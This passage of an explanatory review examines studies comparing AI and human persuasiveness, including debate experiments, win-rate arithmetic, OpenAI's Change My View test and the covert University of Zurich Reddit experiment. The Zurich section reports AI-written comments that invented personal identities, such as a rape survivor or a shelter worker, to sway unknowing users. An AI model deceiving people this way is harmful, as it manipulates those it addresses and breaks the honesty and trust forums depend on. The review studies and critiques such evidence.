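Models do not follow word limits very closely, so the researchers changed the instruction every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, then:

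next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model had averaged 57 words halfway through the study and the goal was 51. Its next target would be (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words, to bring the final average to 51. The method matches only average length, so individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. In the first two experiments, the unrestricted AI moved people by about 14 points relative to the control group. The limits reduced its effect by 4.2 points, so it would still have moved people by roughly 10. AI at human speed may also be more persuasive than debaters in general, because the uncoached debaters trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points, compared with 4.2 for the constrained AI. This comparison is rough because the uncoached debaters took part in a different experiment.

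### Why the limits mattered

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by making more claims. They used software to identify checkable claims, and counted about 37 per conversation for the normal AI and 12 for the constrained one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with about the same gain. An increase from 12 claims to 37 is a little over one and a half doublings. If the number of claims accounted for the whole 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI, each doubling would add about 2.6 points.

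Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The limits also lowered persuadees' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI had understood them fell by only 7 points, and they thought it seemed more human.

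This is not proof, because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims, the length of its messages and the waiting time, and any of these might have mattered. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than word count when both were in the same analysis, and it helped explain why some people were more persuasive than others. Even if making more claims does increase persuasion, there are several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

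Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. Counting only the true claims accounted for 75% of the variation in the results, less than counting all claims did, which suggests that false claims persuaded people too. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

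Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for AI's lead in the quiz. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and a statistical analysis linked these to its success. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but their AI models used fewer such words than the humans did. Both teams could be right, because a person who can't check a trivia answer may go by how sure the other side sounds, whereas an argument over policy leaves more room for evidence. But each team found its explanation by comparing conversations afterward, and neither has tested it by randomly varying only the feature it thinks is responsible.

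### Is speed part of persuasive ability?

Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026) calls the results "definitive" and the limits on the AI "artificial constraints". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models were the strongest persuaders in the study. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* also treats speed and breadth of knowledge as real parts of the AI's ability, and predicts that both will keep improving.

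Others could reasonably argue that an AI which wins only by writing five times as much is just faster at writing. Messages of equal length are a fairer test of whether AI finds better arguments or reads people better, and coached debaters did just as well as AI on that test.

Both sides can accept that the AI led by 4.1 points at full speed and by 0.0 at human speed. They disagree about whether "persuasive ability" includes the ability to write 294 words in a second, and the answer depends on the purpose. A campaign that runs text chats would use the AI at full speed, so it should go by the 4.1-point lead. A psychologist who wants to know whether AI understands people better than debaters do would learn more from the 0.0. A regulator considering limits on the length and speed of an AI's replies needs both figures, because the difference between them is roughly how much such limits would reduce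 the AI's lead.

The experiment also raises a question of fact, because its rules slowed the humans down too. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept people from using AI-written text. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made them slower than people who can paste in prepared answers. Another experiment could test this by letting debaters paste arguments they had written beforehand. If that closed much of the gap, part of AI's lead would come from how slowly people type.

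Typing may especially handicap the canvassers, whose skill comes from talking. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, while people in conversation speak at around 150. At that speed, an AI would need about two minutes to say 294 words, so its advantage in volume would be much smaller on the phone. The human could also use their voice to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether people would do better in speech. They also mention recent studies that found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages.

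The June 2026 version of the paper was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the researchers narrowed the title in November by adding "in text-based dialogue". Liu and colleagues made a similar change. Hölbling and colleagues cite the Liu paper under its earlier title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the title now begins with "When". Neither change withdraws a result, but anyone who quotes the old titles makes a broader claim than the experiments support.

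### Do parity and superiority conflict?

Set side by side, the studies differ in almost everything except the word "persuasive".

| Study | AI | Humans | Medium | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hölbling and colleagues | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Varied | Single messages and chats | No clear difference on average |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4 | Eight Democratic consultants | One short message per issue | Level on left-leaning positions, AI ahead on right-leaning ones |
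| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid online participants | Short chats during a quiz | AI ahead by 7.6 percentage points |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek v3 | Paid online participants from the earlier experiment | Short chats during a quiz | No clear difference overall |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six models, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | Champion debaters | Text conversations of about 14 minutes | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
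| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same kind of AI at human speed and length | Coached champion debaters | Text conversations | A tie |

The meta-analysis that found AI and people equally persuasive covers mostly older models and often single messages, while the comparison with debaters that found AI more persuasive tested newer models in long typed conversations, so both findings can be right. Other measures can also show a tie. In *This House Debates AI*, for instance, a version of Meta's Llama won 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters.

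It is harder to say which difference matters most. Better models are an obvious candidate, but newer studies have also tended to use longer conversations, in which an AI can make more claims. The large British experiment showed that AI is more persuasive in conversation than in single messages. That alone would not give AI a lead over people, who might gain just as much from conversation. Researchers could separate the effect of better models from that of conversation by putting GPT-4 and a 2026 model through the same conversations, against the same people, and then repeating the comparison with single messages. Until someone does this, how much of the lead comes from better models will remain an open factual question, which a definition of "human-level" can't answer.

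The comparison with experts rules out one simple explanation for AI's success, that earlier studies only compared it with people who were untrained or hardly trying. It cannot show that AI beats every kind of expert. World championship debaters are among the best at debating, but persuading a stranger in a text chat is a different skill. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Linch ranks the very best persuaders, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics face to face, above the typical professional, and "genuinely superhuman" persuasion above them.

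All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Messages between friends, or from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective, and the researchers say that AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A comparison with strangers is reasonable for a charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers with a chatbot. But none of these experiments compared chatbots with parents, so they don't show whether a chatbot has more influence over a child than the child's parents do.

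## What does winning a debate show about persuasion?

The champion debaters who lost to AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had earned their titles from debate judges. Researchers have also entered AI in debates and counted how often it wins. But a debate can have different winners depending on how people score it. Suppose two speakers argue about a congestion charge in front of 100 people, of whom 70 support the charge beforehand and 60 afterwards. Four common ways of scoring could give these results:

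| Measure | Result | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trained judge's verdict | The speaker for the charge answered more objections | For |
| Audience vote at the end | 60 to 40 | For |
| Change of opinion | Support fell by 10 | Against |
| Rated quality of argument | 7.5 out of 10 for one speaker, 7 for the other | For |

Only the change of opinion resembles an attitude shift, and it lacks a control group. A judge in a debating competition is supposed to set their own opinion aside, so they can give the win to a speaker who hasn't changed it at all. Another problem with counting changes of opinion is that the speaker against the charge had 70 people to win over and the speaker for it had only 30.

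### Project Debater

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim et al., 2021) describes IBM's Project Debater, an early machine built to debate people live. The machine wrote its speeches using an archive of 400 million newspaper articles. In 2019 it faced the expert debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco. Each side had about 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. According to ZME Science, IBM polled an audience of around 800 before and after the debate.

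Noam Slonim, who led the work, explained in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the side that pulled more votes towards itself won. The audience also said which side had better enriched their knowledge, and the machine scored significantly higher than its human opponents on that question in almost every debate. But when the paper came out, Nature Asia reported that the system had yet to win a debate. Audiences apparently learned more from the machine but still shifted their votes towards the human.

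Slonim's team also asked people to score transcripts without knowing who had produced them. Only expert debaters' opening speeches scored higher than the machine's. The paper concluded that "humans still prevail" in debating.

That conclusion is now out of date. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama won about half of its 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five raters judging each debate. It came sixth of 21 on average score. It generally beat the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only equalled them on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Raters' own opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they had named the winner, whether AI or human. It is hard to tell whether raters named a winner because that side had changed their minds, or adjusted their opinions to match a verdict they had already reached.

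### Does AI "win 64% of debates"?

The best-known percentage in this area, 64%, comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). eWeek used it in the headline *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, and Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reported that AI is more persuasive "64% of the time". But the researchers measured the opinion of one of the two debaters, and the experiment had no judge or audience.

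The researchers recruited 900 Americans and ran 600 debates on 30 topics, such as school uniforms. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. Software then randomly assigned them a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. After ten minutes of typed debate, participants rated their agreement again. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to persuade.

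Debating GPT-4 with personal data, rather than an ordinary human opponent, raised people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that 81% more people did. If 30 in 100 people agreed more with a human opponent afterwards, the odds would be 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 81.2% would mean that about 44 in 100 agreed more with GPT-4.

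The 64.4% is the same result in another form:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates GPT-4, which has personal data about them, while the other debates a human. If their final ratings differ, there is a 64.4% chance that the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more with their opponent. The calculation leaves out pairs whose final ratings are the same, as they can easily be on a five-point scale. If 40% of pairs tied, for example, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more with their opponent in 39% of all pairs and less in 21%. Salvi and colleagues state in their abstract that the figure excludes ties, but Scimex's summary omits this.

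Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which corresponds to winning 55% of the untied pairs. The interval is about 46% to 64%, so GPT-4 in this condition may have been no better than the human opponents. Humans who received personal data did slightly worse than those without it, although that difference could also be due to chance.

None of these figures shows how far anyone moved. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the average changes for the first 820 participants. People who debated another human moved 0.22 of a step away from their opponent's position, while people who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 of a step towards it. The gap of 0.36 of a step equals 9 points on a 0–100 scale, of which only 3.5 are movement towards the AI and the other 5.5 are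 movement away from human opponents.

The researchers suggest that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they spent the debate arguing for their assigned side. GPT-4 without personal data also left its opponents slightly further from its position on average, even though it "won" 55% of untied comparisons. The experiment had no group that argued a side without facing an opponent, so it can't separate the effect of the opponent's arguments from the effect of the participant's own.

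The evidence for the study's best-known conclusion, that personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive, has since weakened. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data rose from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers now say this comparison can't establish that personalisation helps. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans still stands. A small benefit from personalisation would also fit the large British experiment, where it added only 0.4 points.

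GPT-4's lead probably didn't come from writing more, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and the humans wrote longer texts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But GPT-4's opponents in the earlier study were ordinary paid participants, so it may have needed less of an advantage to beat them.

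The contest itself may have affected the ratings too. Participants recognised GPT-4 about three quarters of the time, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. The researchers suggest this may be because people find it easier to accept losing when their opponent isn't human. Their main result remained after they adjusted for whether participants thought they were debating an AI.

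### How a reliable lead becomes a 55% win rate

A win rate of 55% sounds close to a coin toss, but it can come from a large and reliable difference in averages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than champion debaters did. Assume that outcomes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. (This is an assumption for the example, not a figure from the study.) If we pick one AI conversation and one debater's conversation at random, the chance that the AI's has the better result is:

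Φ(4.6 ÷ √(25² + 25²)) = Φ(0.13) ≈ 55%

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The win rate is modest because people differ far more from one another than the AI differs from the debaters, so a debater will often get the better result just by meeting someone easier to persuade.

Averaging removes most of that luck. If each side held 100 conversations and the higher average won, the AI would win about 90% of the time. With 1,000 conversations each, it would almost never lose, though its lead is 4.6 points in every case. A campaign holding thousands of conversations could reasonably say that the choice between an AI and a champion debater matters a lot, even if it hardly matters to a single voter.

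The win rate also depends on how much of the variation between people the researchers remove. If adjusting for people's initial opinions reduced the standard deviation to 15, the same lead would give a win rate of 59%. Two studies can therefore report different win rates for equally persuasive AIs.

### When the judge's job is to find the right answer

Some AI researchers use debate to help people find the truth. They reason that a person who can't check an expert AI's answer may still be able to tell which of two competing AIs is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who could not see the story, chose between the answers. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations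 were genuine.

The paper calls a debater more persuasive than its opponent if judges choose its answer more than half the time, after the two have swapped answers to make the contest fair. The researchers turned these win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A 100-point advantage gives an expected win rate of 64%. The win rate doesn't measure whether the judge held an opinion beforehand or changed it.

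Win rate also differs from the judge's accuracy, which the researchers wanted to improve. When two copies of the same AI debate and swap answers, each must win half the time overall, whether the judge is right every time or no more often than chance. With the strongest debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

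Khan and colleagues also tested a single AI arguing for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges were then right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. AI judges became less accurate when the lone AI was made more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were. An opponent can expose a false claim, which makes the truth easier to defend. Most experiments on AI persuasion have no such opponent, so the encouraging result about debates doesn't carry over to a chatbot arguing one side with a voter.

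The result may not carry over to every debate either. The researchers point out that without the marked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test without a hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and the judges answered both before and after the debates.

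The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI arguing one side brought no improvement. The starting accuracy was low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. The debates changed minds in the right direction, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit spread to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this claim (p = 1.0).

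### Are champion debaters unusually persuasive?

The comparison with experts tests how well debate titles predict persuasion. The 56 debaters had competed for nearly nine years on average. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. As a group, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, with an interval from 6.8 to 9.7.

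The selected laypeople were chosen by a different test. In a three-week tournament, 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and those with the largest estimated effects on opinion advanced. The winners later shifted opinions by 7.2 points, with an interval from 5.8 to 8.7, which overlaps a great deal with the debaters' interval. Overlap doesn't prove that the groups are equal, but the debaters' estimated lead is only 1.1 points, with a rough interval from −1 to 3.

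The debaters also had advantages unrelated to their titles. Unlike the selected laypeople, they helped choose the issues and received about eight hours of paid research time. But the laypeople had more practice on the task itself, having had about 13 conversations compared with the debaters' five.

A debate title is some evidence of persuasive ability, since the debaters were clearly more persuasive than random laypeople. But a three-week tournament found amateurs who were about as persuasive as debaters whom judges had spent years picking out. The study also found no sign that world champions persuade better than semifinalists, although it had too few conversations per debater to rule this out.

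The AI beat both the debaters and the selected laypeople, who had earned their places by changing strangers' minds in the same kind of text chat. Its win over the laypeople partly answers a possible objection that debaters are the wrong experts to beat because they train to impress judges.

### Can AI stand in for the audience?

AI judges are cheap, but in a study by Carro and colleagues they did not respond to debates as people did. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also gave models simulated prior beliefs, some true and some false, to make them more like human judges. In most settings, debate still produced no gain comparable to the one seen in people.

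AI judges can also prefer an argument for reasons unrelated to its content. Khan and colleagues found strong biases linked to the order of the debaters and the length of their arguments, so they had the AI judge each debate twice with the order swapped and set strict word limits. Word limits make the test fairer, but they also remove AI's advantage in producing more text. The choice of judge also matters, since different AI judges gave the same debaters different ratings.

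*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 students and nine AI systems in two ways. In the first ranking, online workers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, and the AI systems took the top nine places. The second ranking followed formal rules under which a debater loses by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim. Students took five of the top ten places in that ranking, and a student came first, though that student was fifteenth in the workers' ranking.

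Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical" persuasiveness, but it may partly measure stubbornness, because each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded. The researchers acknowledge that some models may give in more readily than others. The workers' ranking is also limited, since individual workers often disagreed and judged excerpts of only four turns. Neither ranking measured whether anyone changed their mind.

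Simulated persuadees, AI models that play members of the public and report their opinions before and after a persuasion attempt, raise similar doubts. A model can produce a plausible new rating without having held the old opinion, and a persuader trained on such ratings may learn to change the model's ratings rather than people's opinions. Researchers can check this by trying the same arguments on real people. The reward model in the large British experiment passed a test of this kind, since the replies it picked changed participants' opinions more.

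## What did the experiments on Reddit's Change My View measure?

People who post on Change My View, a Reddit forum with about four million members, have real opinions, unlike simulated persuadees, and have asked to hear the case against them. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a "delta" (Δ, the mathematical symbol for change) and explains what changed and why. *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) describes how a program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard of the users who have earned the most.

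Two well-known tests of AI persuasion used Change My View. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of humans in OpenAI's test, and a mixture of models scored at about the 98th in an undercover experiment.

### What a delta records

A delta is better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, since nobody pays the poster to take part or prompts them for a second rating. But someone whose agreement falls from 90 to 75 out of 100 may not think the change deserves a delta, and a reply that makes the poster more stubborn counts the same as one that does nothing. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of 293,297 comments from the forum, calls the delta an "idiosyncratic, binary signal" that almost certainly misses smaller changes of opinion.

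Deltas can also overstate how much a poster's view changed. In one discussion, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of high-demand subjects gave a delta to a reply for raising "factors that I previously ignored". A person can acknowledge new factors and still support the policy. Deltas are also public, so some posters may award them partly to look open-minded.

Posters have also volunteered to be challenged, which most voters haven't. A high delta rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI would persuade people who don't want to be challenged. Without a control group, we also can't tell how many posters would have changed their minds anyway.

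### OpenAI's test on old threads

The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, a safety report on o1-preview and o1-mini, describes a test in which models wrote replies to existing posts from the forum. OpenAI did not publish these replies there. Human raters saw each post with either an AI's reply or a human's, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one, and called this chance a percentile.

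GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, o1-mini 69.5, GPT-4o 78.1 and o1-preview 81.8. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95. A second *o1 System Card*, published in December 2024, put GPT-4o and the o1 models at roughly 80 to 90. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, gave the same rough range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

The test measures how persuasive an argument looks to a third party, because the raters were not the people who had posted the views. A high score doesn't require good arguments, because a reply graded 2 beats a reply graded 1.

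The scores were not very stable. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* gives later figures of 38 for GPT-3.5 and 77 for o1-mini. GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, so its fall from 50 to 38 probably came from a change in the raters or in the human replies. A ten-point difference between two editions of the test is therefore hard to interpret.

OpenAI was still reporting results from the test in January 2025, and that April it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. It is unclear exactly when OpenAI stopped running the test.

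### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the live forum. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts. The results come from an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which the researchers never formally published.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, another AI chose one through a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted that reply, usually about 15 minutes later. The table shows how often the replies earned deltas. It also shows the percentage of human users with a lower delta rate, first among users with at least 30 comments in the previous year, then among "experts" who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

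| Condition | What was special about it | Delta rate | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | The AI saw only the post | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | The AI also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned | The researchers had trained the model on replies that won deltas | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
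| Human baseline | Users' direct replies to posts | 2.7% | | |

Personal data made no clear difference here. The confidence interval was 13% to 25% with it and 12% to 23% without.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the one between conditions because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human persuaders. Human users choose which posts to answer, and they may write a quick sentence or two for fun. The researchers also excluded posts on which the AI would have needed recent knowledge.

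The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts the AI had replied to, because those posts had since disappeared from the forum. If posters who never engage with their challengers are more likely to delete their posts, the remaining 478 would come disproportionately from persuadable people. The draft does not say whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts.

We can check how much this might matter by assuming the worst, that no deleted post had produced a delta. If deletions were spread evenly over the conditions, the generic rate would become:

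16.8% × 478 ÷ 1,061 = 7.6%

That is still nearly three times the human rate. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole operation, a rate of 7.7%. This isn't directly comparable with the 2.7% either, because the human baseline counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that followed a person's first reply. The AI's advantage over typical users was probably real, but "six times as persuasive" may well be too high.

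### Invented identities

Many of the AI's comments included false personal stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found one account that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" about the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

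Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 42.9%, the AI adopted an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or being a survivor of something. Formal credentials appeared in 3.9% of comments, claims of personal experience in 64.7%, and appeals to outside sources such as laws and research in 74.8%. An AI model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in a sample of 100 identity labels.

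These figures show how common the tactic was but do not measure how well it worked. The released comments are not labeled by condition or model, and the experiment did not randomly vary whether the AI could lie about itself.

### The complaint and the decision not to publish

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators informed the forum's users in April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, profiled them from their posting histories and broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They also said the ethics committee had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to advise against publication.

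The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it. They said the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI. The university's ethics committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that it could not stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal.

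The draft says that the committee approved the study. However, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports the university's account that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the study began.

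Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish and issued a fuller apology. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently stopped using the data.

Whether the harm was "minimal" depends partly on whose harm is counted. The university considered the risk of trauma to individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the harm to the forum, which works only if people trust that they are talking to other people. The decision not to publish also has a scientific drawback, because the draft's figures still circulate although no journal's referees have examined the full study.

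### Why the 78th percentile offline and the 98th live?

OpenAI's percentile is the chance that one AI reply beats one human reply, while the Zurich percentile is the share of users whose average success rate was lower than the AI's. Averages vary less than single replies, so the same lead produces a higher percentile among users. Linch compares the two results and concludes that GPT-4o changed minds much more effectively on the live forum, by more than a standard deviation, but the difference in measures could explain some of that gap.

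Assume that the quality of replies follows a bell curve, that AI replies vary as much as human ones, and that a quarter of the variance among human replies comes from some users being consistently better than others. (The quarter is made up for this example.) The standard deviation of users' averages is then half that of single replies. If an AI reply beats a human one 78.1% of the time, then:

AI's lead = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.781) ≈ 1.10 standard deviations

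share of users below the AI = Φ(1.10 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 98.6%

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. An AI with the same persuasiveness on the live forum could therefore be at the 78th percentile by OpenAI's method and close to the 99th by the Zurich method.

The human replies used for comparison also differed. OpenAI says it collected "existing persuasive human responses", while the Zurich baseline includes every direct reply to a post, about 97% of which earned no delta. If OpenAI mostly used replies that had earned deltas, its models were compared with much more persuasive human replies than Zurich's were.

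The AI also differed. In the live experiment, the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, although Linch describes it as a test of GPT-4o. Only the community-aligned condition used GPT-4o alone, in a specially trained version, and it reached the 89th percentile among users. Choosing the best of 16 drafts may also have helped. A similar method helped in the large British experiment, but the model that picked the replies there was trained on real changes of opinion.

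False personal claims may also have contributed, since a poster can argue with a statistic more easily than with a stranger's account of being abused. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. That is a good reason to include lying in a test of dangerous persuasion, but including it means the result does not show how persuasive an honest AI would have been.

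Speed is a less convincing explanation. The poster is more likely to notice early replies, but the researchers say their results held after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared. The number of AI comments can't explain the result, because the delta rate is the share of replies that earned a delta.

Paid raters were the judges in one case and the posters themselves in the other, a difference that could have widened or narrowed the gap. Researchers could test this by having raters grade the Zurich comments and checking whether the highest-graded ones had won the most deltas.

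### Does the 98th percentile mean "superhuman"?

The 98th percentile is above OpenAI's cut-off of 95 for superhuman performance, but OpenAI set that cut-off for its own kind of percentile. We can roughly convert the Zurich result to that kind by comparing one generic AI reply with one human reply. The AI wins if only its reply earns a delta, loses if only the human's does, and gets half a point for a tie. Its chance of winning is then:

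50% + (16.8% − 2.7%) ÷ 2 ≈ 57%

Most of these comparisons are ties because most replies earn no delta. Excluding ties, the AI wins about 88% of comparisons. The same delta rates can therefore give the AI a score of 57, 88 or nearly 99, and only the last is above 95.

The comparison group matters more than the arithmetic. The 98th percentile of forum users is a high rank among hobbyists, and 97% of the direct replies in the baseline won no delta. The experts are a better comparison, but about 2% of them had a higher delta rate than the personalised AI. A few of them may have been lucky, since 30 comments are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. "Superhuman" should mean better than the best people when they are trying, and this experiment did not test that. It is decent evidence that AI models from 2024 could win deltas more often than nearly all regular users of the forum.

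### What could an experiment with consent establish?

The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who ask first, but they would have refused this study. A similar experiment might therefore need a different forum, where posters agree in advance that some replies may come from an AI, without knowing which ones.

Researchers could then randomly assign each post to receive an extra reply from an AI, an extra reply from a skilled human with the same deadline, or no extra reply. The last group would be the control group that the Zurich experiment lacked. Posters could privately rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. This would give both a delta rate and an attitude shift for the same people, and show how many points a poster's view typically moves when they award a delta. To study part of the effect of invented identities, researchers could let some human and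 AI persuaders use true, clearly attributed stories from consenting people, and restrict the others to impersonal arguments. This would test the effect of personal stories without deceiving anyone, but not the added effect of pretending that the story is one's own.

People who know that an AI may be present could be more suspicious, so the results might underestimate what a covert campaign could do. But in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot widened the range of arguments even when it was openly labelled as AI. They did not measure changes of opinion. No later forum experiment seems to have repeated the Zurich comparison with consent.

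## How long does the change of opinion last?

Most of the opinion ratings described so far date from the minutes after a conversation. To find out what remains later, researchers contact the same people again, repeat the questions, and compare the persuaded group with the control group once more. The control group is even more important at this stage, because months of news can move everybody's opinion. Retention is then:

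retention = effect at the later date ÷ effect right after the persuasion

A persuader can stay ahead of a rival even when most of its effect disappears. Suppose persuader A shifts opinions by 12 points and persuader B by 6, and a quarter of each effect remains after six months. A's effect is then 3 points and B's is 1.5. A is still twice as persuasive as B, but its lead has fallen from 6 points to 1.5. High retention doesn't guarantee a large lasting effect either. A persuader who shifts opinions by 1 point, all of which remains after six months, still has a smaller lasting effect than A.

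People can also disagree only about the word "durable", which can mean that some effect is still detectable or that most of it remains. In the large British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote of "durable changes in attitudes" when well under half of the effect remained after a month. Someone who calls the same result short-lived may agree with them on every number.

### The first month

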